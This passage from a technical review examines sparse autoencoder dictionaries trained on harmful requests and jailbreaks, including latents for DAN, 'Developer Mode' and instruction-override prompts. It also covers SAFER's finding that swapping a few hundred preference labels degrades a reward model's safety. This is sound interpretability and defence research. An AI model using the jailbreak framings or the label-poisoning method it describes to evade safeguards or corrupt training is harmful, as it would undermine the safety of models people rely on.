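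Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind study, answered that harmful intent is a concept people want to detect, so a dictionary that fails to isolate it is less useful whatever the reason. Nanda would have accepted a result slightly below the probe's, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the dictionary had not found the right concepts. The detection result was one of several reasons the team gave SAE research a lower priority. Others were various groups' failed attempts to use latents to steer models and remove knowledge from them.

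Each argument fits some of the results. The reconstruction test supports Nanda, because the probe can use the whole dictionary and still loses performance on unfamiliar prompts. Marks's objection applies to the classifiers with 20 latents or fewer, which could fail even with a perfect dictionary if harmful intent has many components. A comment on the *Takeaways* post makes the same point about complex tasks in general.

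Latents may help more when no examples of harm are available. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) treats unsafe prompts as departures from safe data. Applying one existing detector to latents instead of raw activations raised its mean AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. The gain is substantial, but the score is still far below those achieved with labelled examples on Gemma. The method suits developers who don't yet know what kind of misuse to expect, and so couldn't have oversampled it in the SAE's training data either.

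### Gemma Scope 2 and training on Gemma's own replies

DeepMind applied the lesson about chat data to its next set of dictionaries, released in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned every base-model dictionary on conversations to make a counterpart for the chat model. The user prompts came from LMSYS and OpenAssistant, another public collection, and the corresponding Gemma model wrote the replies.

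This avoids the Qwen experiment's mismatch between the model and the logged replies. For harmful requests in LMSYS, the new dictionaries are trained on Gemma's own responses, including any refusals. McDougall and colleagues did not reset a large share of latents, citing earlier results at DeepMind that this is usually unnecessary.

The new dictionaries were therefore trained on the harmful requests in LMSYS, but the researchers do not say they deliberately oversampled harmful prompts or jailbreaks. They also changed the training method, adding a penalty on latents that fire very often and Matryoshka training, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the rest. Google DeepMind (2025) says Matryoshka training helps dictionaries detect more useful concepts. If the new dictionaries detect harmful intent better than the old ones, the cause could be the conversations,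 the training method or the newer model.

The technical paper evaluates reconstruction, how often latents fire and how interpretable they are, mostly on pretraining text. Its evaluations do not include the harmful-intent test, and McDougall and colleagues list detecting or fixing jailbreaks among the open problems the dictionaries might help with. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports success with a defence that alters latents while the model runs, using only public, general-purpose dictionaries. It leaves training a dictionary specifically for jailbreaks to future work.

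## Llama 3.1: a dictionary trained further on harmful requests and jailbreaks

The prompts DeepMind added to its chat data came from two sources, used four jailbreaks, and made no measurable difference to detection. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used far more text from far more sources. They continued training a published dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B on 654 million tokens, half of them from collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The adapted dictionary reconstructs such text much better than the original and has latents for several well-known jailbreak templates.

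This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether harmful requests and jailbreaks give a dictionary latents that general text does not. But Li and colleagues did not continue the training on general text alone for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many of the latents are new. The dictionary was a side experiment in a paper whose main product is Less is Safer (LIS), a set of 2,400 examples for fine-tuning language models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Li and colleagues used latents to help choose the examples, and they tried the adapted dictionary in place of the original for this step.

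### The starting dictionary and the added text

The original dictionary is one of 256 that He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released in *Llama Scope*. It has 131,072 latents and reconstructs the residual stream after layer 24 of the model's 32. He and colleagues trained it on the base model's activations on SlimPajama, using a TopK encoder with 50 latents per token. They then converted it to JumpReLU with a threshold that keeps about 50 latents active on average.

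For the safety half of the new mixture, Li and colleagues merged 51 public sources. One is WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts and replies based on jailbreak tactics from real user logs. Others include BeaverTails, the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench, and TRIDENT, a set of harmful prompts generated using many personas. Each document is a prompt, followed by a reply if the source provides one. After removing exact duplicates and non-English text, the researchers had 1.45 million documents with 327 million tokens, compared with about 4,000 examples in DeepMind's training set.

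They added an equal amount of SlimPajama text and made one pass over the mixture, again with a TopK encoder and 50 latents per token. The peak learning rate was a fifth of the original. They then converted the result to JumpReLU so that it could replace the original dictionary directly.

| Measure | Original | Adapted, TopK | Adapted, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, safety text | 0.730 | 0.847 | 0.843 |
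| Explained variance, general text | 0.756 | 0.759 | 0.760 |
| L0, safety text | 50 | 50 | 46 |
| L0, general text | 50 | 50 | 54 |

On safety text, the unexplained share of the variance fell from 27.0% to 15.7%, even though the final dictionary used slightly fewer latents per token. Reconstruction of general text did not get worse. The researchers measured the safety figures on 1% of the safety documents, which they had kept out of training. But they had removed only exact duplicates, so the training and held-out sets could contain the same prompt with different replies, or the same jailbreak template with different requests. The improvement may therefore be smaller on safety text that is unlike the training data.

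The general half of the mixture probably prevented the decline on general text that usually follows further training on a narrow domain. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary further on United Nations debates alone. Its explained variance rose from 0.695 to 0.850 on the debates but fell from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text.

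### Scoring latents by how often they fire

To find the safety-related latents among 131,072, Li and colleagues compared how often each one fires on two sets of prompts. The safety set was TRIDENT-Edge, a part of TRIDENT with 18,773 prompts, and the general set was Alpaca. A latent counts as active on a prompt if it fires on any of its tokens. If p_s is the share of TRIDENT-Edge prompts on which the latent is active, and p_g is the share of Alpaca prompts, then

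score = ln[(p_s + ε) / (1 − p_s + ε)] − ln[(p_g + ε) / (1 − p_g + ε)]

Each of the two terms is a log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of prompts that activate the latent to prompts that do not. The small constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The researchers preferred log-odds to a simple difference in frequency because log-odds can give even a rare latent a high score. They labelled every latent that scored above zero as safety-related.

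As an example, the adapted dictionary has a latent for instructions to adopt the DAN persona, with a published score of 8.58. The paper does not state ε, but the published scores fit a value of 10⁻⁸. With that value, a latent that fires on one TRIDENT-Edge prompt and on no Alpaca prompt gets

ln(1/18,772) − ln(10⁻⁸) ≈ −9.84 + 18.42 = 8.58

This equals the published score, so the DAN latent probably fired on only one of 18,773 prompts. The score is high mostly because of the choice of ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the same latent would score about 4.

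The cutoff at zero is also very loose. A latent that fires on one prompt in each set scores about 1.0 and counts as safety-related only because TRIDENT-Edge is smaller than Alpaca, which has about 52,000 prompts. In the original dictionary, 77,291 latents fired on TRIDENT-Edge, and 54,390 of them (70%) had a positive score.

Li and colleagues also had a language model read the published descriptions of the original latents and judge which ones concern safety. This gives a check on the score:

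- Of all latents that fired on TRIDENT-Edge, the language model judged 11.3% to be safety-related.
- Of those with a positive score, it judged 13.8% to be safety-related.

A positive score is therefore only weak evidence that an individual latent is safety-related, but a very high score is stronger evidence. The researchers checked the 50 highest-scoring latents by hand and classed 40 as safety-related, though they counted generously and included one for women's health and reproductive rights. The other ten include latents for pedicures and for academic positions.

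Li and colleagues attribute the latent for academic positions to the style of the data, since safety prompts often ask the model to play an academic and Alpaca prompts seldom do. Anthropic's classifier had a similar problem with academic formatting, which it associated with harmlessness. Li and colleagues accept such errors because they consider missing a risk worse than including a redundant latent. That is reasonable for choosing varied training examples, but it makes the score a poor way to count the safety concepts in a dictionary.

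### Latents for harm topics and jailbreak templates

The adapted dictionary had 58,729 latents with a positive score on TRIDENT-Edge, 4,339 more than the original. With OR-Bench as the safety set, the number rose from 30,861 in the original to 34,367 in the adapted dictionary.

Of the 58,729 latents, 11,776 have an index (a fixed position in the dictionary) that was not in the original safety-related set. The table shows the published examples, and its last column gives the number of TRIDENT-Edge prompts that each score implies if ε is 10⁻⁸ and the latent never fires on Alpaca.

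| Latent's description | Score | Implied prompts |
|---|---|---|
| "Layering" in money laundering | 13.72 | 169 |
| The word "self-harm" | 13.70 | 166 |
| Stalking and harassment | 12.74 | 64 |
| Illegal online marketplaces | 12.73 | 63 |
| Paying earlier investors with new money | 11.91 | 28 |
| Stealing personal information | 11.80 | 25 |
| The word "bypass" or "bypassing" | 12.41 | 46 |
| Instructing the model to adopt a persona | 12.02 | 31 |
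| Instructions for bypassing content policies | 10.37 | 6 |
| "Developer Mode" responses | 9.97 | 4 |
| Instructing an AI to adopt the DAN persona | 8.58 | 1 |
| Attempts to override instructions or jailbreak | 8.58 | 1 |

The last six rows concern jailbreaks. Jailbreak framing is rare in general text, so by the frequency argument, extra examples should help most with jailbreaks. "Developer Mode" prompts tell a model that it is in a special mode without restrictions, and such templates are common in the sources that Li and colleagues used. Arditi's dictionary for the chat version of the same model was trained on a mixture of web text and chat logs, and it also had a latent for DAN prompts.

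The descriptions don't show how general these latents are. Several name a single word. A latent for the DAN persona may fire on any persona with no rules, or only on the text of one widely copied prompt. The sleeper-agent experiment by Bricken and colleagues gives some reason to expect the narrower kind, because new text alone mostly produced latents for single tokens. Researchers could test this by rewording the jailbreaks and checking whether the latents still fire. Li and colleagues did not do this, and they did not use the latents for steering.

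They write that most of the 11,776 latents relate to harmful topics, a much higher share than the 13.8% found among the original positive-scoring latents. They also report a second group related to jailbreak templates, but give no counts for either group. Training on safety text may have changed many latents, but part of the difference could come from how the latents were described. For the original dictionary, the researchers used descriptions from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents. For the adapted one, they had a language model write new descriptions from the passages in the training mixture that activated each latent most strongly. Half of that mixture is safety text, so even an unchanged latent could get a new description that mentions harm.

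### How many of the latents are new

The figure of 11,776 comes from comparing the labels at each index before and after training, not the latents themselves. Since the set grew by only 4,339, about 7,437 indices must also have left it. A concept that moved from one index to another would count as both a departure and an arrival, even though the dictionary had gained no new concept.

The count could also be lower than the true number of new concepts. If a latent for one harmful topic turned into a latent for another, its index would have stayed in the set, and the new topic would not have been counted as new.

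Li and colleagues warn that a latent's index may not keep its meaning after the extra training. They measured the cosine similarity between each latent's decoder direction before and after this training and found a mean of 0.73. This corresponds to an angle of about 43 degrees, which is a considerable change but still far closer than chance, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost perpendicular.

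Small changes in how readily a latent fires can also move it in or out of the set. This matters most for the latents that fired on only one TRIDENT-Edge prompt. The original dictionary could have had the same latent at the same index, but the latent would be missing from the original set if its activation on that prompt was just below the threshold. Converting to JumpReLU gave the adapted dictionary its own threshold, which could have caused such changes even if the latents' directions stayed the same.

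At least some of the harm topics were not new. The original dictionary already had latents for biological weapons (score 15.19), self-harm and suicide (score 13.82), torture, sexual violence, cybersecurity threats and legal loopholes. By the same calculation as before, the old self-harm latent fired on about 186 TRIDENT-Edge prompts, close to the 166 for the newly labelled latent for the word "self-harm". The newly labelled latent may be a narrower version of the old one, as in feature splitting.

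The evidence of novelty is somewhat better for jailbreaks. Among the 50 highest-scoring original latents, the only one about jailbreaking concerns removing manufacturers' restrictions from smartphones. However, a latent for chatbot jailbreaks would probably not have appeared in that list even if it existed, because TRIDENT-Edge seems to contain few of the well-known templates. Researchers could settle this by running DAN and Developer Mode prompts through the original dictionary and looking for latents that fire on them and on little else.

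### How much two dictionaries differ by chance

Even if thousands of latents in the adapted dictionary had no counterpart in the original, the safety text might not be the cause. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on identical data in an identical order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's directions and once using the decoder's. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

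Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. For example, in one pair of dictionaries, a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations had no real counterpart in the other dictionary. A latent for money laundering that appears after safety text is added could also be due to chance.

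The overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. TopK dictionaries also differed more from one another than ReLU dictionaries did. Li and colleagues used a TopK dictionary for a closely related model, and it was the same size as the dictionary with 30% overlap.

Paulo and Belrose's 30% figure comes from dictionaries that both started from random weights, so it does not apply directly to the adapted dictionary, which started from the trained original. A common starting point should keep many latents in place. For example, DeepMind used the same random seed for every Gemma Scope dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably explains why other researchers could match latents across layers so well. The size of the effect for Llama Scope is unknown. The mean similarity of 0.73 is barely above the seed study's threshold of 0.7, so a sizeable share of the latents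 may fall below it.

The latents most relevant to jailbreaks may also be among the least stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents for GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. An average of about 75% of them did, a much higher rate than in the Llama study, but the model and the dictionaries were smaller and the rule for a match was less strict.

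Most latents appeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. The unstable ones fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, versus 0.44% for the stable ones, and responded more often to surface features such as punctuation, capital letters and parts of words. Latents for the exact wording of a jailbreak template might also be unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across dictionaries, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space in every dictionary. Each dictionary seemed to divide that region differently. So a latent in an adapted dictionary could seem new because it had no close match in the original, even though several of the original's latents together covered the same region. A user who wants one readable latent would benefit, but the adapted dictionary would not represent anything the original had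 missed.

The better reconstruction of safety text doesn't settle the question either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, the model predicted text from the dictionaries' reconstructions almost as well as it did from those of the 500-million-token dictionary. The latents took much longer to match. Under the same strict rule as the seed study, only 2% of the latents in one type of dictionary matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

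Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct text about equally well with largely different latents. The adapted dictionary's general latents may have changed even though its score on general text held steady. Its higher score on safety text means that it now represents such text more accurately, but the improvement could come from new latents or from old ones adjusted to fit that text better.

### A comparison that would isolate the data

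The missing control is a second dictionary that starts from the same Llama Scope weights and trains for another 654 million tokens on SlimPajama alone, with the same settings. Researchers could then match the latents in both new dictionaries to those in the original by direction rather than index. If the safety-trained dictionary had many more unmatched latents than the control, the safety text would plausibly have caused the excess. A language model would have to describe the latents in both dictionaries from the same passages, without being told which dictionary each latent came from.

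Each kind of training would need more than one run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable latents are across seeds alongside reconstruction scores. Here the starting weights are fixed, so the runs would differ in the order of the data. If a latent for Developer Mode prompts appeared in every safety run and no general run, that would be good evidence that the added text produced it.

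The safety documents differ from SlimPajama in format as well as content, since they are short and mostly consist of requests to an assistant with its replies. This problem also affected the Qwen experiment. Another control, a third dictionary trained on the same amount of harmless requests and replies, would show which latents come from that format. For example, people also ask chatbots to play harmless roles, so the latent for adopting a persona might appear in this dictionary too. If it did, jailbreak prompts would not be needed to produce it.

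Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment shows one way to make such comparisons. Bricken and colleagues trained one dictionary further in separate branches, changing only the text, only the language model, or first one and then the other. As a baseline, they also ran their automatic test for relevance on random samples of latents. It flagged 3 to 4% of these, compared with 8 to 17% of the latents that had changed most. Li and colleagues could apply the same check by having a language model label the 11,776 latents and an equally large random sample.

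A different training method would avoid much of the problem. Koriagin and colleagues freeze the original dictionary and train a small extra one on the part of the activation that the original fails to reconstruct:

e = x − x̂

The extra dictionary produces an approximation ê of this error, and the final reconstruction is x̂ + ê. The old latents do not change, so their indices keep their meaning, and all the new latents are in the extra dictionary. Koriagin and colleagues tested the method on a smaller Llama Scope dictionary, with 32,768 latents, for the same layer 24. They added 1,024 latents for each subject, with about five active per token.

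| Text | Explained variance, original | Explained variance, with extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.668 | 0.756 |

The scores on general text changed by less than 1%. The extra latents for the UN debates were less similar to existing latents than the latents added by two other methods of extending a dictionary were.

Koriagin and colleagues did not try safety text. An extra dictionary trained on Llama Scope's reconstruction errors on the 51 safety sources would show fairly directly what Llama Scope had missed. Its latents would still need checking, because the errors also include whatever the old latents reconstructed too weakly, so an extra latent might only correct an old one. A second extra dictionary, trained on errors from general text, would show how many latents of this kind appear without any safety text.

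### Choosing examples for fine-tuning

Li and colleagues tested the adapted dictionary on one practical task, which was choosing the examples for LIS. Their procedure adds one prompt at a time. At each step, it takes the prompt with the highest value of

(safety-related latents not yet covered by the chosen prompts) / (words in the prompt)

Without the division, the procedure would favour long prompts, such as jailbreaks. The researchers chose 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Edge and 1,200 from OR-Bench. Language models then rewrote the OR-Bench prompts until a safety classifier flagged them while a stronger model still judged them harmless.

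An earlier experiment, which used the original dictionary, suggests that latents are useful for this. The researchers used five methods to choose sets of 1,200 prompts from another part of TRIDENT, then fine-tuned Llama on each set. The set chosen by latents per word led to the lowest rate of unsafe answers on five of six tests. On jailbreak prompts from the benchmark SALAD-Bench, for example, the rate was 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for a random set.

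Li and colleagues tested the adapted dictionary by repeating the whole procedure with it. They used the result to fine-tune the base model of Qwen3.5 9B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They define recall as 100 minus the average rate of unsafe answers on six tests, precision as 100 minus the average rate of refusals on five sets of harmless prompts, and F1 as the harmonic mean of the two.

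| Model | Dictionary | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 95.62 | 72.27 | 82.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Adapted | 95.76 | 67.80 | 79.39 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Original | 90.27 | 84.13 | 87.09 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Adapted | 92.27 | 84.05 | 87.97 |

F1 rose by 0.88 points on Qwen3.5 but fell by 2.93 on Llama because Llama refused more harmless prompts. On one over-refusal test, PHTest, its refusal rate rose from 27.7% to 38.3%.

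The results on jailbreaks were more encouraging. On the jailbreak prompts in the S-Eval benchmark, unsafe answers fell from 26.2% to 18.5% for Qwen3.5 and from 12.5% to 10.7% for Llama. On the jailbreak prompts in SALAD-Bench, they fell from 8.0% to 2.7% for Qwen3.5 and hardly changed for Llama. On a third jailbreak test, the share of unsafe answers rose slightly for both models. The published rates for that test are all multiples of about 0.65%, which suggests it has about 155 prompts and that the increases amount to two answers for Llama and four for Qwen3.5.

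Li and colleagues suggest that the gains may come from the new latents for jailbreak templates. The persona latent could have contributed, since it seems to fire on 31 prompts in TRIDENT-Edge. Latents such as the one for DAN are less likely to have contributed, because a latent that fires on a single prompt can only make the procedure more likely to choose that prompt. Many other latents also changed, and any of them could have affected which prompts the procedure chose.

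Chance may also have played a part. The two sets of 2,400 examples have 914 in common. Li and colleagues also reran the rewriting step, so the harmless prompts would probably have differed somewhat even with the same dictionary. They report no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much F1 varies between runs of the same setup. F1 also changed with the method of choosing latents. When they kept the original dictionary but let a language model decide which latents were safety-related, F1 fell by 7.9 points on Llama and 1.2 on Qwen3.5.

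Another problem is that the text used to adapt the dictionary included prompts from the benchmarks in this evaluation, which made up about 42,000 (2.9%) of the safety documents. Li and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models were not trained on this text and that the dictionary was not trained on the models' answers. This rules out direct copying, but the benchmark prompts could have given the dictionary latents for the benchmarks' own topics and templates. The procedure would then have favoured training examples that resemble the tests. Training the dictionary without those prompts would remove this doubt.

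Li and colleagues conclude that a public general-purpose dictionary is enough for their purpose and that the adapted one mainly adds robustness to jailbreaks. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second.

### Refusal in a base model

We can learn little about refusal from the adapted dictionary, because Llama 3.1 8B Base has had no chat training to make it refuse. Some of the replies in the safety text are refusals, so the dictionary may have learned latents for phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a latent that fires when the model reads those words is different from one that fires when the model is about to refuse. Li and colleagues did not compute the refusal direction r. They also describe no template tokens in the training text, and the clearest refusal latents in the Qwen experiment fired on those tokens.

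Comparing the dictionaries with r would still be worthwhile, because a base-model dictionary trained on chat logs rebuilt r comparatively well in the Qwen experiment. Researchers could compute r from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, and find the latent most similar to r in the original dictionary and in the adapted one.

There is some evidence that Llama Scope dictionaries work on the chat model. He et al. applied them to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on WildChat conversations and found that, except at the last layer, L0 and the model's next-token predictions were not notably worse than on the base model.

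But latent activations may change even when reconstruction is good. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on four datasets, one of which is WildJailbreak. The cosine similarity between the raw activations stayed above 0.96, but when the same activations were passed through an existing dictionary, the similarity between the latent activations fell as low as 0.56. The largest changes were in the deeper layers, and layer 24 is fairly deep in Llama 3.1 8B. A latent that marks jailbreak templates in the base model might therefore fire on different prompts in the chat model, so researchers would have to test it again there before using it to study refusal.

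## Dictionaries trained on small safety datasets or on harmless prompts only

The adapted Llama dictionary was trained on equal amounts of safety text and general text. Other researchers used more extreme mixes. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained a dictionary on web text and then on a small safety dataset alone. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, also known as ConceptGuard, used only harmful prompts. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* describes dictionaries trained only on examples considered safe. Koriagin and colleagues trained their extra dictionaries on a single subject but kept a general dictionary alongside them.

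| Training data | Amount | Latents | Latents singled out | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety preference pairs | 100 million tokens, then sentence ends from about 102,000 pairs | 16,384 | 32 for safety | Altering the preference data |
| Harmful prompts only | Up to 1,500 prompts | 8,192 | 134 with a clear meaning | Blocking harmful prompts |
| One new subject, old dictionary fixed | 1 billion tokens | 1,024 extra | All the extra latents | Reconstruction |
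| Safe examples only | About 206,000 activations | 16,384 | The 25 to 400 most frequent | Detecting unsafe answers |

### Web text first, safety data second

SAFER trains its dictionary on the activations of a reward model, which scores replies to prompts. Developers use these scores to train chat models. A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen reply and a rejected one, so bad pairs can make the chat model less safe. Shi and colleagues wanted to find the pairs that matter most for safety. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and 3B as reward models on about 102,000 pairs from two public safety datasets.

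Because safety data is scarce, they trained the dictionary in two stages, first on web text to learn a broad set of latents, then on the preference pairs to adjust those latents towards safety. In the second stage they used only the activations at the end of each sentence, reasoning that safety depends on the meaning of a whole passage and that activations at punctuation marks tend to contain this information.

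To find safety latents, the researchers added up each latent's activations over all chosen replies (h⁺) and over all rejected ones (h⁻), again at sentence ends, and computed

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all latents. A positive score means that the latent is more active in chosen replies. The highest-ranked latent scored 0.59, so it was at least 3.9 times as active in chosen replies as in rejected ones.

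The constant C pulls the scores of rare latents towards zero. A latent with 1% of the average total activation scores only about 0.01, even if it never fires on a rejected reply. By contrast, the log-odds score used for the adapted Llama dictionary can rank a latent highly after a single firing. The SAFER score is less sensitive to chance, but it would also be low for a latent that detects a rare jailbreak template.

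GPT-4o then rated the top-ranked latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that scored 5. On a random sample of 500 latents, GPT-4o's ratings matched human annotators' ratings more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. The selected latents concern topics such as data privacy, insults, cybercrime and refusing to help with illegal acts. A reward model processes finished replies, so the refusal latents here respond to the text of a refusal. In Qwen 1.5, the clearest refusal latents fired before the model had answered.

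Some descriptions fit the scores poorly. GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as responding to content that promotes harm, yet the latent is more active in the safer replies. Another latent is more active in rejected replies, although its description mentions respect, consent and avoiding harm. A relevance rating of 5 therefore shows that a latent is related to safety, but not whether it is more active in the safer or the rejected reply.

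### Changing the preference data

Shi and colleagues next scored every pair. For each reply they added up the activations of the latents with positive s_i, subtracted those of the latents with negative s_i, and divided by the number of tokens:

pair score = Φ(chosen) / length of chosen − Φ(rejected) / length of rejected

Φ is the sum of positive-latent activations minus the sum of negative-latent activations. Training on a pair with a high score strongly pushes the reward model to prefer the safe reply. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained a new reward model on the relabeled data, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark with separate safety and chat sections. The unaltered 1B model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

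| How the researchers chose pairs (1B model) | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By latents, web text only | 91.1 | 73.8 | 88.0 |
| By latents, after the safety stage | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 pairs was enough to lower the safety score by nine points, and even swapping 5% did not lower the chat score. Selecting pairs by the reward model's own scores was much less precise and damaged chat more than safety. GPT-4o-mini did worse when asked to rate the pairs directly. Swapping 5% of the pairs based on its ratings hardly changed the safety score but cut the chat score to 76.8.

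Removing the lowest-scoring pairs had a smaller effect in the other direction. With 4% removed, safety rose from 92.3 to 94.2 for the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for the 3B model. The published examples suggest that this also discards useful data. In one low-scoring pair, the chosen reply helps the user misuse someone's personal information, which looks like a labelling error. In another, the chosen reply explains how to make an animated GIF from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use, and the rejected reply refuses. Removing pairs like the second discards examples that teach the model not to refuse too much. Shi and colleagues give a similar reason why removing more data brought no further gains.

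The table's last two rows are one of the few direct tests of whether safety data makes a dictionary more useful. The safety stage made a large difference at 0.5% but very little at 5%. When pairs were removed, the dictionary with the safety stage did better at 4% (94.2 against 90.3), while the web-text dictionary did slightly better at 8%.

Changing other settings weakened the 0.5% attack almost as much as leaving out the safety data. The safety score was 90.7 with 16 latents instead of 32, and 89.6 with C multiplied by ten. The researchers report no repeated runs for these comparisons, so part of the differences may be due to chance. The second stage also used the same preference pairs that the dictionary later scored, and it switched training from all tokens to sentence ends. With all tokens in the second stage, removing 4% of pairs gave 93.1 instead of 94.2, so the choice of tokens probably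 accounts for some of the benefit.

Shi and colleagues did not run a control that continued training on sentence ends from harmless conversations, which would have separated the effect of the topic from that of the format. They also did not compare latents before and after the safety stage or rank the pairs with a linear probe. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that safety data is useful, but no evidence that it produces new latents.

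In a small causal test, multiplying one latent's activation by five raised the scores of chosen replies by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs and 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. The latent was for refusing harm and discouraging violence.

### Training on harmful prompts alone

Aswal and Hudelot used no general text. They drew 500 prompts from each of three collections of harmful requests, had GPT-4.1 rewrite them as indirect questions, and kept those that got a harmful answer from Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on the output of the model's first attention layer, using 1.2 million tokens in total. Unless the prompts averaged more than 800 tokens, training must have repeated them.

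The researchers classed 7,719 of the latents (94%) as dead because their mean activation was 0.005 or less. This criterion is looser than requiring that a latent never fire. A latent with an activation of 1 on one token in 250 would count as dead, even though a good latent for a rare concept might behave this way. The researchers acknowledge that some of the discarded latents may be useful.

Of the 473 active latents, 339 responded mainly to punctuation, common words and boilerplate. The researchers had given every prompt the same opening about a hypothetical scenario, and one latent fired on the word "here" in that opening. This fits the frequency argument, because a phrase that occurs in every training example is worth a latent even if it has little to do with harm. The same phrase would have been far too rare in general text to be worth one.

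That left 134 latents with a clear meaning. To find out which kinds of harm they represented, Aswal and Hudelot listed the categories of the ten prompts that activated each latent most strongly.

| Category | Latents (of 134) |
|---|---|
| Illegal or dangerous acts | 131 |
| Hateful or discriminatory content | 87 |
| Breaches of privacy or data security | 74 |
| False or misleading information | 70 |
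| Risks to users' mental health and safety | 34 |
| No category | 27 |

Every latent fell into more than one category, about three on average. The researchers conclude that the latents still mix several concepts and attribute the dominance of the illegal activities category to the training data. More than 50 of their detailed prompt labels, from tax evasion to arson, belong to that category, compared with seven for hate speech.

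But the method would give much the same result for latents with no preference. If a third of the prompts concern illegal activities, ten random prompts will include at least one of them 98% of the time, and 131 out of 134 is also 98%. The paper does not give the category's share of the prompts, but the category's share of the labels suggests it was at least a third. The count therefore shows that the data was unbalanced, but not what the latents respond to. Comparing each category's share of a latent's top prompts with its share of the whole dataset would reveal any preference.

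Balanced categories would probably help the dictionary too, because rarer harms would be more likely to get their own latents. The data also contained no harmless requests. Without harmless uses of the same words, the dictionary had no basis for learning separate latents for topics such as computer security and hacking. The choice of layer limits the latents further, because the first attention layer mostly carries information about words and short phrases.

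Aswal and Hudelot tested the latents by using them to block prompts. They counted a latent as firing if its activation was well above its average. They tried several rules on 250 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and 250 harmless ones written by GPT-4.1.

| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 134 latents fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
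| At least 8 latents fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B, a safety classifier | 39.2% | 0% |
| The chat model's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |

The best rule caught twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard but also blocked a fifth of the harmless ones. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, about 96% of the prompts it blocked would be harmless. The researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds on these same 500 prompts, which would inflate the results. They did not compare the dictionary with one trained on general text or with a linear probe, so the test provides little evidence about whether training on harmful prompts helps.

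### Training a second dictionary on the first one's errors

Narrow data does less damage if it cannot overwrite what a general dictionary has learned. The extra dictionaries of Koriagin and colleagues, which learn to predict the error e of a fixed original, have this advantage. Each one computes its prediction from the activation x:

ê = W_dec′ σ(W_enc′ x + b′)

Training minimises ‖e − ê‖², and the function σ keeps only the largest activations. The extra dictionary's decoder has no constant term, so the dictionary adds nothing when none of its latents fires.

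Besides Llama Scope, the researchers tested the method on their own dictionary for Qwen2.5 7B. Explained variance rose from 0.571 to 0.716 on chemistry, from 0.455 to 0.725 on Russian and from 0.693 to 0.774 on United Nations debates. On general text it started at 0.719 and never fell below 0.717 with one extra dictionary, or 0.712 with all three. A developer could therefore keep separate extra dictionaries for fraud, weapons and jailbreak framing, and use only those a task requires.

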